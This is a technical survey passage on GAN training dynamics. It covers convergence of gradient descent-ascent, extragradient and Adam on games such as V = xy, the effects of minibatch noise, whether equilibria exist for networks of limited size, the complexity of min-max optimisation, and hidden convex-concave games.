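An optimal discriminator may itself be a problem when the data are images. In *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019) trained a GAN on handwritten digits until it produced good images, then froze the generator and kept training the discriminator. The discriminator's loss quickly fell to almost zero, although it had stayed stable while both networks trained. Schäfer and colleagues argue that a discriminator with enough capacity can use invisible flaws to separate real from generated images perfectly, and that its scores are then a poor measure of image quality.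 The Gaussian models avoid this problem because their distributions overlap and their discriminators have few weights.

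## Minibatch noise and finite step sizes in the game V = xy

The failures in the previous sections came from the shape of V or the form of the discriminator. The game V = xy, in which x minimises V and y maximises it, has neither problem. It is convex-concave, and its gradient flow circles the equilibrium at x = y = 0. The finite step size and minibatch noise determine whether training moves towards the equilibrium or away from it.

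### Simultaneous, alternating and look-ahead steps

A simultaneous GDA step of size h gives

x_new = x − hy,  y_new = y + hx

Squaring and adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h², and therefore the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). The distance grows because each step follows the tangent to the circle, which leads outwards. With h = 0.1, 1,000 steps cover 100 units of time and multiply the distance by about 145. Smaller steps only slow this growth. With h = 0.01, the same 100 units take 10,000 steps and multiply the distance by about 1.65.

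In the alternating version, the update to y uses x_new instead of x. The quantity x² + y² − hxy then stays constant, so for h below 2 the players stay on an ellipse. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that alternating steps stay bounded and cycle in zero-sum games of this kind.

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original point:

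x̃ = x − hy,  ỹ = y + hx

x_new = x − hỹ,  y_new = y + hx̃

The trial point lies further round the circle, where the tangent has turned, so the real step leads slightly inwards. Each real step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 − h² + h⁴), which is below 1 for any h between 0 and 1. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives the corresponding results for all three methods when x and y are vectors.

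| Method | Factor per step | Distance after 1,000 steps of size 0.1, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | √(1 + h²) | 145 |
| Alternating | varies around the ellipse | between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Extragradient | √(1 − h² + h⁴) | 0.007 |

The average of the points reached by alternating steps does converge. Each step changes y by h·x_new, so over T steps the values of x add up to (y_T − y_0)/h. This sum stays bounded, so the average shrinks like 1/T. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1, it is within about 0.02 of the equilibrium. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) uses such an average for players whose strategies must stay within fixed sets, and halves the step size whenever an accumulated error term passes a bound. Averaging is less reliable for neural networks, because averaging the weights of two good generators can give a bad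 one.

Extragradient converges only because its steps have a finite size. Its inward pull per step is proportional to h², so if the steps shrink, it can stop short of the equilibrium. For example, the step sizes ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on have an infinite sum, so the players keep circling, but the sum of their squares is finite. The distance from the equilibrium then settles at 1.36 times its starting value under simultaneous GDA and 0.74 times under extragradient. Convergence theorems for noisy gradients usually require steps that shrink in this way.

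### How a minibatch undoes the look-ahead

Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*, constructed a game in which extragradient converges with exact gradients and diverges with minibatches. In its simplest form, each of n data points has its own pair of weights:

V = (1/n) Σ x_i y_i

These are n separate copies of V = xy. A minibatch provides gradients only for the pairs whose data points it contains. Noisy extragradient draws one minibatch for the trial step and another, independently, for the real step. Let p be the fraction of the data in each minibatch, and let each step move the pairs in its minibatch by h times their gradients. One pair can then meet with three outcomes:

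| Minibatches that contain the pair | Probability | Factor for its squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both | p² | 1 − h² + h⁴ |
| Only the real step's | p(1 − p) | 1 + h² |
| Only the trial step's, or neither | 1 − p | 1 |

If the trial step leaves a pair where it was, the real step is an ordinary simultaneous step and moves the pair outwards. On average, the squared distance is multiplied by

1 + p(1 − 2p)h² + p²h⁴

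This factor exceeds 1 for every step size when p is at most one half. With h = 0.1 and minibatches of one data point out of 100, the factor is only 1.000098, but each pass over the data takes 100 steps. After 1,000 passes, the root-mean-square distance has grown about 134-fold, almost as much as with exact simultaneous steps.

The noise in this example disappears at the equilibrium, where every pair has zero gradient, so it does not move the players away from a solution they have reached. The same sampling would be harmless in minimisation. For example, if the players were minimising the sum of all x_i² + y_i², every small minibatch step would shrink the pairs it sampled. The method fails to converge in the game because the trial and real steps use different minibatches. Using the same minibatch for both would restore convergence here, because every pair that moved would then make a complete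 extragradient step.

Chavdarova and colleagues reconcile their result with an older theorem by Juditsky and colleagues, which shows that the average of noisy extragradient steps converges. That theorem applies when the weights are confined to a bounded set. In the example, the weights would drift out to the set's boundary and circle there, while their average approached the equilibrium at a rate that depends on the size of the set.

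Chavdarova and colleagues propose reducing the noise. Their algorithm periodically stores a snapshot of the weights and computes the full gradient there. Between snapshots, it takes the minibatch gradient at the current weights, subtracts the gradient of the same minibatch at the snapshot, and adds the full gradient at the snapshot. Most of the noise cancels when the current weights are close to the snapshot. They tested this on a version of the game with 100 data points and added random linear terms, and of the stochastic methods they tried, only theirs and its variants converged. The evidence for this game is experimental, because their convergence theorem requires curvature that V = xy lacks. One pass over the data takes about five times as much computation as with ordinary stochastic gradients.

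They also trained image GANs and scored them with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. The FID compares the mean and covariance of features that an image-recognition network computes from real and generated images, and lower is better. With deep networks, every run of noisy extragradient combined with the optimiser Adam eventually collapsed, while no run of the variance-reduced method did. The best scores were less one-sided:

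| Method | FID on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | FID on SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating steps with Adam | 21.70 | 5.66 |
| Extragradient with Adam | 18.65 | 5.14 |
| Variance-reduced extragradient | 23.56 | 4.81 |
| The same, started from the best extragradient weights | 16.77 | 4.88 |

Less noise thus made training more stable but did not always improve the images. A simpler way to reduce noise is to use larger minibatches. Chavdarova and colleagues cite an experiment by Brock and colleagues in which minibatches eight times as large raised the Inception Score, another measure of image quality, by 46% on the ImageNet data set.

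### Attracting cycles that contain no critical point

Even with exact gradients, a method that succeeds on V = xy may fail on a game that differs from it only slightly. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, analysed a family of methods that includes simultaneous and alternating GDA and extragradient, with noisy gradients and shrinking steps. They proved that these methods all follow the gradient flow in the long run. With a single loss function, the flow can settle only at critical points, but in a game it can also settle on a limit cycle. If the flow has an attracting cycle, every method in the family converges to it with high probability, provided training starts close enough and the steps are small enough.

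Their first example adds a small term to the familiar game:

V = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

Along the flow,

d/dt ½(x² + y²) = ε(y² − y⁴)

If ε is small, the trajectory is almost a circle of some radius r, on which y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8. These averages are equal when r² = 4/3. Smaller circles grow and larger ones shrink, so trajectories approach a cycle with a radius of about 1.15, and neither method stops at any point on it.

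If the step size h is fixed, the outcome depends on its value. Near the origin, the added term pushes outwards at a rate of about ε/2, while extragradient pulls inwards at about h/2. The cycle therefore traps extragradient only if h is below roughly ε, a condition that shrinking steps eventually meet. Larger steps lead to the origin, which is not an equilibrium. When x = 0, V has a local minimum in y at y = 0, so the player choosing y could gain by changing it. The game has no equilibrium for any method to find.

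The second example of Hsieh and colleagues has a rest point near (0.08, 0.41) that attracts nearby trajectories. Two limit cycles surround it, an inner one that repels trajectories and an outer one that attracts them, so training that starts outside the inner cycle is very unlikely to reach the rest point. Hsieh and colleagues call this point desirable, but it is not an equilibrium in the strict sense, since the second derivative of V with respect to y is about +0.37 there and y could again gain by moving. Averaging the steps did not help in these examples, because the averages stopped at points that were not critical. Adam also failed on both games. Hsieh and colleagues left open whether large GANs run into such cycles.

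### Two learning rates

Heusel and colleagues proposed giving the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates, and adapted a 1997 theorem by Borkar that allows for minibatch noise. It assumes the following:

1. The gradients are Lipschitz functions of the weights, which excludes networks with ReLU activations.
2. Both learning rates shrink to zero, with infinite sums and finite sums of squares, and the generator's rate becomes vanishingly small compared with the discriminator's.
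3. The minibatch noise averages to zero and has bounded variance.
4. For each fixed θ, the discriminator's flow has a locally attracting point λ(θ), which is a Lipschitz function of θ. The generator's flow against λ(θ) has a locally attracting point θ⋆.
5. The weights stay bounded.

Training then converges to (θ⋆, λ(θ⋆)) with probability 1. Borkar's original version required global attractors, and the local version needs an additional assumption from later work.

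The convergence result depends mostly on the fourth assumption. It requires that the discriminator would converge if the generator were held fixed, and that the generator would converge against a discriminator that had already converged. The game V = xy does not satisfy this assumption, because y keeps growing or falling for as long as x is held at any value other than 0. Even with separate learning rates, a for x and b for y, each simultaneous step multiplies bx² + ay² by 1 + ab, so the players still spiral outwards.

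Heusel and colleagues call the limit a local Nash equilibrium, which is too strong. A game from Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, provides a counterexample. In simplified form it is

V = xy − x²/2 − μy²/2,  with μ between 0 and 1

For fixed x, the flow takes y to x/μ. With y at this value, dx/dt = −(1/μ − 1)x, so x goes to 0. The assumptions hold and the players converge to (0, 0). But if y stays at 0, V = −x²/2, and x can lower V by moving in either direction. (0, 0) is a Stackelberg equilibrium, where x has no better choice if y responds optimally to every move.

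The same game shows how much faster y has to learn. If y learns r times as fast as x, the Jacobian is

J = [1, −1; r, −rμ]

The matrix has a positive determinant, so both eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when the sum of the diagonal entries, 1 − rμ, is negative. This requires r > 1/μ. For μ = 0.01, y must learn more than 100 times as fast as x.

Li, Farnia and colleagues proved that this is the worst case near a Stackelberg equilibrium. Let L bound the second derivatives of V, let μ be the smallest curvature of V in y, and let κ = L/μ. Any ratio above κ ensures local convergence if the steps are small enough, but for any ratio up to κ there is a game in which simultaneous GDA fails to converge. Earlier theory required a ratio of order κ², or 10,000 instead of 100 in this example. The number of steps grows in proportion to the ratio, so a higher ratio than necessary wastes time.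 Their guarantee for noisy gradients also needs large minibatches, which must be about four times as large to get twice as close to the equilibrium. For V = xy, μ is zero and no finite ratio is enough.

### What the image scores say about learning rates

In 2017, Heusel and colleagues compared separate learning rates with a single learning rate on two kinds of image GAN, DCGAN and WGAN-GP, and tuned the rates for each experiment. The table gives the best FID they reached.

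| Network and data | Discriminator's rate | Generator's rate | FID, separate rates | FID, single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA (faces) | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, SVHN | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, LSUN (bedrooms) | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
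| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Separate learning rates gave better scores in every experiment, but these results only weakly support the theorem. In all four DCGAN experiments the generator's rate was 5 to 50 times the discriminator's, whereas the theorem assumes that the discriminator learns faster. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate does not translate directly into how much one player disturbs the other. In the WGAN-GP experiments the discriminator's rate was three times the generator's, but the single-rate version gave the discriminator five steps for each generator step, so separate rates reduced the discriminator's advantage there too. The scores show that tuning two rates works better than tuning one, which could be true for many reasons.

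Their small test problem, V = (1 + x²)(100 − y²), has a similar weakness. At its saddle point the second derivatives are 200 in x and −2 in y, and the mixed derivative is zero, so there is no rotation near the solution. A single learning rate works badly because the two curvatures are so different, which is a familiar difficulty in ordinary minimisation.

Li, Farnia and colleagues trained WGAN-GP on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 with plain simultaneous GDA, keeping the discriminator's learning rate at 0.001. Training was fastest when the generator's rate was also 0.001. Lowering the generator's rate by a factor of 10 or 100 slowed training and led to a worse final Wasserstein distance. The hardest games require a ratio above κ, but a much smaller ratio was evidently enough for these GANs.

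### Adam

Most people train GANs with Adam rather than GDA or extragradient. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by the learning rate h times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. The parameter β sets how much of the old gradient average is kept at each step, and ρ does the same for the squared gradient. Heusel and colleagues extended their theorem to this optimiser by comparing Adam to a heavy ball rolling with friction, but they still assumed that each player's flow settles.

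Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, worked out when Adam converges near an equilibrium if both players use it with exact gradients. Let a + ib be an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of the ordinary gradient flow, and let c be the small constant that Adam adds under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Under mild conditions, in games where rotation is strong in at least one direction, Adam converges locally if and only if

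h < 2√c (1 − β²)|a| / [(1 + β²)(a² + b²) + 2β(b² − a²)]

for every eigenvalue. For β = 0, this is the limit for simultaneous GDA from the eigenvalue test, multiplied by √c. The factor appears because the gradients vanish at the equilibrium, which leaves only √c in the denominator of Adam's step.

In V = xy, a is zero, so the learning-rate limit is also zero and Adam diverges at any setting. With some damping, the limit can still be very small. For the eigenvalues −0.01 ± i, which limit GDA to steps of about 0.02, Adam with c = 10⁻⁸ converges only if its learning rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁶ for β = 0, or below about 10⁻⁷ for β = 0.9. Feng and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴ in their GAN experiments, and at that rate Adam could not settle exactly at such an equilibrium. With minibatches, however, the squared gradients would not average to zero there, and the larger denominator would make the steps smaller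 than this noise-free analysis assumes.

The formula also shows that more momentum makes convergence harder when rotation dominates, whereas in minimisation a larger β can allow a larger learning rate. A plausible reason is that old gradients were computed for the other player's earlier position, and the right direction has changed by the time Adam uses them. Negative values of β allow even larger steps, which is consistent with earlier reports that negative momentum can stabilise GANs.

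Feng and colleagues tested the effect of both parameters on GANs with two network architectures, trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and STL-10 in minibatches of 64. Smaller β and larger ρ gave smaller gradients during training, as they had predicted from a differential equation that approximates Adam. Runs with smaller gradients tended to have higher Inception Scores. The prediction relies on a heuristic argument that the coupling between the players outweighs each player's own curvature. The experiments support the prediction but do not show that training converged.

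## Networks of limited size: whether there is an equilibrium to converge to

Convergence theory usually takes an equilibrium as given and examines whether training reaches it. In function space the equilibrium exists and is unique, with p_g equal to p_data and D equal to ½ wherever there are data. It still exists for networks in the realizable case, where the generator can match the data distribution exactly. But a generator that exactly reproduces the training set has only memorised it. Common ways of regularising the generator prevent even that, as Farnia and Ozdaglar point out in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*. Outside the realizable case, a small discriminator can fail to detect that a generator is far from the data, and if the generator is small, the game may have no equilibrium.

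### What a discriminator with p weights misses

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a distribution on a moderate number of points can fool every discriminator with p weights. Draw m points at random from the data distribution, and let the generator output each with probability 1/m. If

m ≥ cpΔ² log(Lp/ε) / ε²

then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), no discriminator with p weights achieves a value more than ε above what it would get by always answering ½. Here c is a universal constant, Δ bounds the discriminator's payoff on a single sample, and L bounds how fast that payoff changes with the weights. The logarithm in the 2014 value function is unbounded, so the theorem applies to variants such as log(δ + (1 − δ)D) with a small positive δ.

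The proof approximates the infinite set of discriminators with a finite grid. For one fixed discriminator, the average payoff over m random points differs from the true average by more than ε/4 with probability at most 2e^(−ε²m/2Δ²). Discriminators with similar weights have similar payoffs, so a grid of roughly (Lp/ε)^p weight settings is fine enough that moving any discriminator to its nearest grid point changes each average by at most ε/8. Once m exceeds the bound, the number of grid points times the probability of a large error is far below 1. The sample average is then probably within ε/4 of the true average at every grid point, and therefore within ε/2 for every discriminator.

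By the usual measures of distance, however, such a generator can be far from the target distribution. Its JSD from any continuous density is log 2, the largest possible value. Arora and colleagues show that its Wasserstein distance from a d-dimensional normal distribution, scaled so that a typical sample has length about 1, stays above 1.1 unless m grows exponentially with d. Yet this generator and a discriminator that always outputs ½ form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε. Giving the discriminator more real data does not help, because the limit comes from p.

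The bound is too loose to be of much use for ordinary data sets. For a million weights and ε = 0.1, it requires 100 million points even if we ignore the constant and the logarithm, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. The theorem therefore does not show that a GAN that memorised CIFAR-10 would fool a discriminator of this size.

### Games without an equilibrium

Arora and colleagues also give an example in which the generator is too small. The data are three equally likely points on a circle, at 0°, 120° and 240°. The generator always outputs a single point, at an angle it chooses. The discriminator's output is a narrow bump of height 1, whose centre it chooses, and V is its average output on real data minus its average output on generated data. The generator can always lower V to about −⅔ or less by moving to the top of the bump, and the discriminator can always raise V to about ⅓ by centring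 the bump on a data point far from the generated one. At an equilibrium neither player could improve, so V would have to be both at most about −⅔ and at least about ⅓, which is impossible.

The same reasoning applies whenever the generator can place all its samples on any single point and the discriminator can output ½ everywhere. For any fixed D, the generator can place its samples at the point where D takes its highest value, M. V is then at most log M + log(1 − M), which never exceeds −1.39, the value of V when D outputs ½ everywhere. An equilibrium therefore requires a generator against which no available discriminator can raise V above −1.39. The same argument holds for the WGAN, with 0 in place of −1.39.

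Farnia and Ozdaglar's simplest example is a one-dimensional WGAN. Let the data be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and let the generator be G(z) = wz + u with standard normal noise and |w| ≤ 1. The generator cannot spread its samples widely enough. Its best choice is w = 1 and u = 0, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.80 from the data. The best discriminator against it has the score |x|, because real samples tend to lie further from 0. With this discriminator held fixed and w = 1,

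V = E|x| − E|z + u| ≈ 1.60 − E|z + u|

This is 0.80 at u = 0, 0.43 at u = 1 and −1.40 at u = 3. The generator gains by moving away from the data, in either direction and without limit.

No other choice of w and u avoids the problem. The data are always more spread out than the generated samples, so the best score is a convex function that rises on both sides. V is then concave in u and has no minimum. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove similar results for the 2014 value function with an unrestricted discriminator and for a WGAN based on squared distance.

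An equilibrium can exist even if the generator cannot match the data. If the data have a standard deviation of ½ and the generator must keep |w| ≥ 1, the best score is −|x|, and the generator cannot do better than w = 1 and u = 0. This generator cannot place all its samples at one point, so the argument above does not apply.

An equilibrium does not guarantee convergence either. In a second version of the circle example, the generator outputs three points with equal probability and the discriminator averages three bumps. Placing all the points and bumps on the data gives an equilibrium, by symmetry. But Arora and colleagues prove that if all three generated points start at 0° and the players take turns making their best responses, the points stay together and jump close to a different data point in every round.

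### Mixtures of generators

Mixing generators restores the equilibrium in the normal example. If w stays at 1 but the shift u is drawn at random from a normal distribution with variance 3, the output has variance 4, the same as the data. This mixture and a constant discriminator form an equilibrium.

That mixture is infinite, but Arora and colleagues proved that a finite one is enough for an approximate equilibrium. If a single generator can come arbitrarily close to outputting any one point, then an even mixture of

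T = CpΔ² log(LL′p/ε) / ε²

generators, with a discriminator that always answers ½, is an equilibrium up to ε. C is another constant, and L′ bounds how fast the discriminator's output changes with its input. The proof draws T generators from an optimal infinite mixture and repeats the counting argument. One such infinite mixture consists of generators that each output a single data point. The finite mixture may therefore be nothing more than the small sample that fooled the discriminator before, so the theorem does not promise that the generator learns the distribution.

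A single larger network can also imitate the mixture by running all T generators in parallel and using one extra noise variable to switch off all but one of them. This takes p²/ε² weights, up to constant and logarithmic factors, and gives an approximate equilibrium between two individual networks.

The result led to a training method called MIX+GAN, which trains several generators and discriminators together and learns how often to use each one. Some components tended to drop out during training, so Arora and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the weights of the mixture close to equal. They measured the Inception Score, where higher is better, on CIFAR-10 for DCGANs that used the images' labels and WGANs that did not.

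| Method | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| DCGAN | 7.16 |
| DCGAN with five times as many weights | 7.34 |
| Mixture of five DCGANs | 7.72 |
| WGAN | 3.82 |
| Mixture of five WGANs | 4.04 |

The larger DCGAN shows that extra weights alone do not explain the improvement. But five generators are far fewer than the theorem requires, and a better score does not show that training reached an equilibrium. The WGAN mixture ended with a lower loss than the single WGAN, though its loss fell less smoothly. The existence of a good mixture does not prove that gradient flow on a mixture converges.

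### Letting the discriminator react

An equilibrium in the usual sense assumes that the discriminator stays still when the generator moves. In training it reacts. Farnia and Ozdaglar build a limited reaction into the value function:

V_λ(G, D) = max over D′ of [V(G, D′) − (λ/2)‖D′ − D‖²]

The norm is the root-mean-square difference between the slopes of D′ and D at the data. A λ-proximal equilibrium is an equilibrium of V_λ. If λ is infinite, the discriminator cannot change in response to the generator, and a proximal equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium. If λ = 0, the discriminator can change freely, and the best generator with its best discriminator qualifies, which is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator moving first. A proximal equilibrium for one value of λ is also a proximal equilibrium for all smaller values.

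For the WGAN based on squared distance, they prove that the best generator belongs to a proximal equilibrium if the set of optimal discriminators is convex. In this WGAN, the score of a generated sample y is the maximum over x of D(x) − ½(x − y)². In the normal example, the best discriminator is D(x) = x²/4, and holding it fixed gives

V = 1 − (w² + u²)/2

If the generator starts at w = 1 and u = 0, changing its shift to u lowers V from ½ to ½ − u²/2. With λ = 1, the discriminator can respond by changing its score to x²/4 − 2ux/3. The value minus the penalty for this change is then ½ + u²/6, so the generator no longer gains by shifting.

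The theorem for the ordinary WGAN also requires every real sample to travel at least some minimum distance to reach the generated distribution. The normal example fails this condition because the best plan moves x to x/2, so samples near 0 hardly move. A direct calculation shows that this example has no proximal equilibrium. A small shift u lowers V by about 0.40u² against the fixed score |x|, and the discriminator's reaction recovers only about 0.27u³/λ, so for every positive λ the generator benefits from a small enough shift. The benefit is at most about 0.001 for λ = 0.1. Still, *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021), which uses proximal equilibria to assess training, goes too far in calling their existence guaranteed.

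Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three kinds of GAN (WGAN-GP, a WGAN with clipped weights, and a 2014-style GAN whose discriminator has a limited slope) on handwritten digits and on faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six cases V fell quickly and the images deteriorated badly, so training had not ended at an equilibrium. The games may still have equilibria that training failed to find. Measurements of gradients and curvature in trained GANs test the end points more directly.

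When they repeated the test with V_λ and λ = 0.1, the value and the images changed little in five of the six cases. The exception was WGAN-GP on faces, where the value still fell, but only a third as much as before. Training with V_λ from the start raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 in all four comparisons, for instance from 5.62 to 6.12 for the larger GAN with a limited slope. However, this method used 20 discriminator steps per generator step, compared with five in ordinary training, which may account for some of the gain.

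### An equilibrium against smaller opponents

Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, keep single networks and ordinary best responses, but limit the size of the opponents. They prove that there are a discriminator and a generator with p weights each that are in approximate equilibrium against all opponents of a smaller size. More precisely, the most that a small discriminator can achieve against this generator exceeds the least that a small generator can achieve against this discriminator by at most ε, plus a term that shrinks as the allowed size of the weights grows. The theorem assumes the following:

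1. V is linear in the discriminator's function and in the generated distribution. This holds for the WGAN but not for the 2014 value function, which is concave in D without being linear.
2. The weights are bounded, and V changes at a bounded rate with the weights and with the functions and distributions they define.
3. The generator is a ReLU network whose only noise input is one number between 0 and 1. The smaller generators keep their outputs within a fixed box and are constant for inputs outside that interval.

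The proof first allows averages of small discriminators and mixtures of small generators. These form convex sets, and V is convex-concave on them, so a classical minimax theorem gives an equilibrium. A sampling argument like Arora and colleagues' then replaces the averages and mixtures with finite ones. Finally, the proof expresses each finite average or mixture as a single larger network. An average of K discriminators is a network with K times as many weights. To mix K generators, the larger network divides the noise interval into K parts and runs one generator on each.

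If the small networks have q weights each, about q/ε² of them are needed, or about q²/ε² weights in total. The theorem therefore limits what opponents can gain against a network with p weights only if they have at most about ε√p weights. For p = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 weights, ignoring constants and logarithms. Opponents with p weights may still gain, so the theorem does not contradict the examples with no equilibrium.

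Unlike Arora and colleagues' construction, this one needs no special switching units and does not require the generator to fool the discriminator. Gidel and colleagues think the theorem could extend to other activations and to more noise inputs, but they have not proved it. Their experiment used the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide their soldiers among several battlefields. Two small networks trained with gradient descent-ascent became hard to exploit, even though they had 16 noise inputs. This supports the idea that single networks can approximate mixed strategies, but it is not evidence about GANs.

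### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies how much computation it takes to find an equilibrium of a general smooth function on a bounded set. A global equilibrium may not exist. For example, V = (x − y)² with x and y between 0 and 1 has none, because the minimising player does best by setting x equal to y, while the maximising player does best by moving y away from x. Deciding whether even an approximate global equilibrium exists is NP-hard.

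They therefore turned to a local version, in which neither player can gain more than ε by moving at most δ. If δ is below √(2ε/L), where L bounds how fast the gradient changes, such a point always exists. Finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. They also proved, without relying on unproven conjectures, that any algorithm that only queries the function's values and gradients can need exponentially many queries as the dimension grows. For the corresponding minimisation task, the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

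These proofs use constraints that couple the players, so that one player's move changes which moves the other may make. GANs have no such constraints, since each network's weights can change regardless of the other's. Coupling alone can make a problem hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves PPAD-hardness under such constraints even when the value is linear in each player's variables, as V = xy is.

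Results from 2026 removed this limitation. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-hard when each player has separate constraints. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, then proved the exponential query bound for this case. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showed that even with one variable per player, any deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries at least proportional to 1/√ε, so 100 times the accuracy can take 10 times as many queries.

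These are all worst-case results. They show that every algorithm fails on some functions, which the proofs construct by encoding a hard combinatorial problem in V. Nobody has shown that the value function of a GAN trained on photographs resembles these functions. Worst-case bounds also rule out an efficient general method for finding global minima, as Bernasconi and colleagues note, but ordinary neural networks often reach a training loss close to zero. Extra structure can also make the problem tractable. If V is concave in the discriminator's weights and the constraints are separate, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a suitable local solution. Kontonis and colleagues' quadratic discriminator has this concavity.

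For GANs, the local problem can also have an easy and useless solution. If all the weights of a discriminator with at least one hidden layer are zero, D is ½ everywhere. The generator's gradient vanishes because every sample gets the same score. Changing the discriminator's output layer shifts all scores equally, which to first order helps on real samples exactly as much as it hurts on generated ones. Changing an earlier layer has no effect while the output weights are zero. Both gradients therefore vanish whatever the generator produces, and finding this point takes no search. A useful convergence theorem for GANs has to guarantee more than vanishing gradients, and it has to use some property of V that general smooth functions lack.

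## Games with a hidden convex-concave structure: carrying the proof over to weights

A GAN's value function does have a property that general smooth functions lack. It is convex-concave in the density and the discriminator's outputs, even though it is not convex-concave in the weights. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, built a convergence theory on this kind of structure. They study games of the form

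min over θ, max over φ of L(F(θ), G(φ))

where L is convex-concave, and F and G are smooth maps from each player's weights to a list of outputs. (In this section G is the maximiser's map, not the generator.) They call these hidden convex-concave games. The players compete through their outputs but can change only their weights, and because F and G may be curved, the game need not be convex in θ or concave in φ.

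The goal is to find weights whose outputs (p, q) form an equilibrium of L, so that neither player could gain even if it could choose its output directly. This rules out the many other rest points where an output stays fixed only because its gradient with respect to the weights is zero.

### The distance argument with a different distance

Flokas and colleagues assume that each output has its own weights. The output f_i depends only on θ_i, which may be a number or a vector, and g_j depends only on φ_j. By the chain rule, gradient flow in the weights moves the outputs according to

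df_i/dt = −‖∇f_i‖² ∂L/∂f_i,  dg_j/dt = ‖∇g_j‖² ∂L/∂g_j

This is the function-space flow, except that each output moves at its own speed. The tangent kernel K is zero between different outputs. If f is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), for example, the speed factor ‖∇f‖² is f²(1 − f)², which is 1/16 at f = ½ and about 640 times smaller at f = 0.01.

With uneven speeds, the ordinary distance to the equilibrium can grow, because one output may move away quickly while another approaches slowly. The remedy is to measure distance in a way that divides the speeds out. Under the flow, θ_i can only move back and forth along the curve that gradient ascent on f_i would trace from the same starting weights. Since f_i rises steadily along this curve, its value determines the position of θ_i, and ‖∇f_i‖² is therefore a function s_i(f_i) of the output alone. Write r_j(g_j) for the corresponding function of g_j.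 Flokas and colleagues define

H = Σ ∫ (z − p_i)/s_i(z) dz + Σ ∫ (z − q_j)/r_j(z) dz

where the integrals run from p_i to f_i and from q_j to g_j. H is zero at the solution and positive elsewhere. When we differentiate it along the flow, the speed factors cancel:

dH/dt = −(F − p)·∂L/∂F + (G − q)·∂L/∂G

The right-hand side equals the rate at which half the squared distance changes in an ordinary convex-concave game, with outputs in place of weights. Convexity and concavity again make it zero or negative. H depends on the starting weights, because different starting weights lie on different curves.

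If L is strictly convex in F or strictly concave in G, the outputs converge to an equilibrium of L. If L is strictly concave in G, for example, H can stop falling only when G = q, and G can stay at q only if F is also at an equilibrium. If L is bilinear, dH/dt is zero and the outputs never settle at the solution unless they start there. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, showed that such games can cycle or repeatedly return close to where they started.

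### Safe starts

The theorem covers only initial weights that Flokas and colleagues call safe. Initial weights are safe for a solution (p, q) if every output has a nonzero gradient there and the curve through those weights reaches every output value the solution requires.

If the solution requires an output of 3 from the generator in an earlier example, which always outputs w³ − 3w, only starts above w = 1 are safe, because the output never exceeds 2 from any other start. Sigmoid outputs avoid this problem, since every start can reach every value between 0 and 1.

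A safe start need not be close to the equilibrium, so the guarantee is much stronger than the local theorems for GANs. But it does not bound the convergence time, and a sigmoid output that starts near 0 may take a very long time to move. If L has no strict curvature, adding (λ/2)‖F‖² − (λ/2)‖G‖² provides it, and the outputs then converge exponentially to the new equilibrium at a rate that depends on the start. The added terms can also move the equilibrium, but Flokas and colleagues prove that a small λ moves it only a little if the matrix of second derivatives of L is invertible there.

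### A WGAN with two weights

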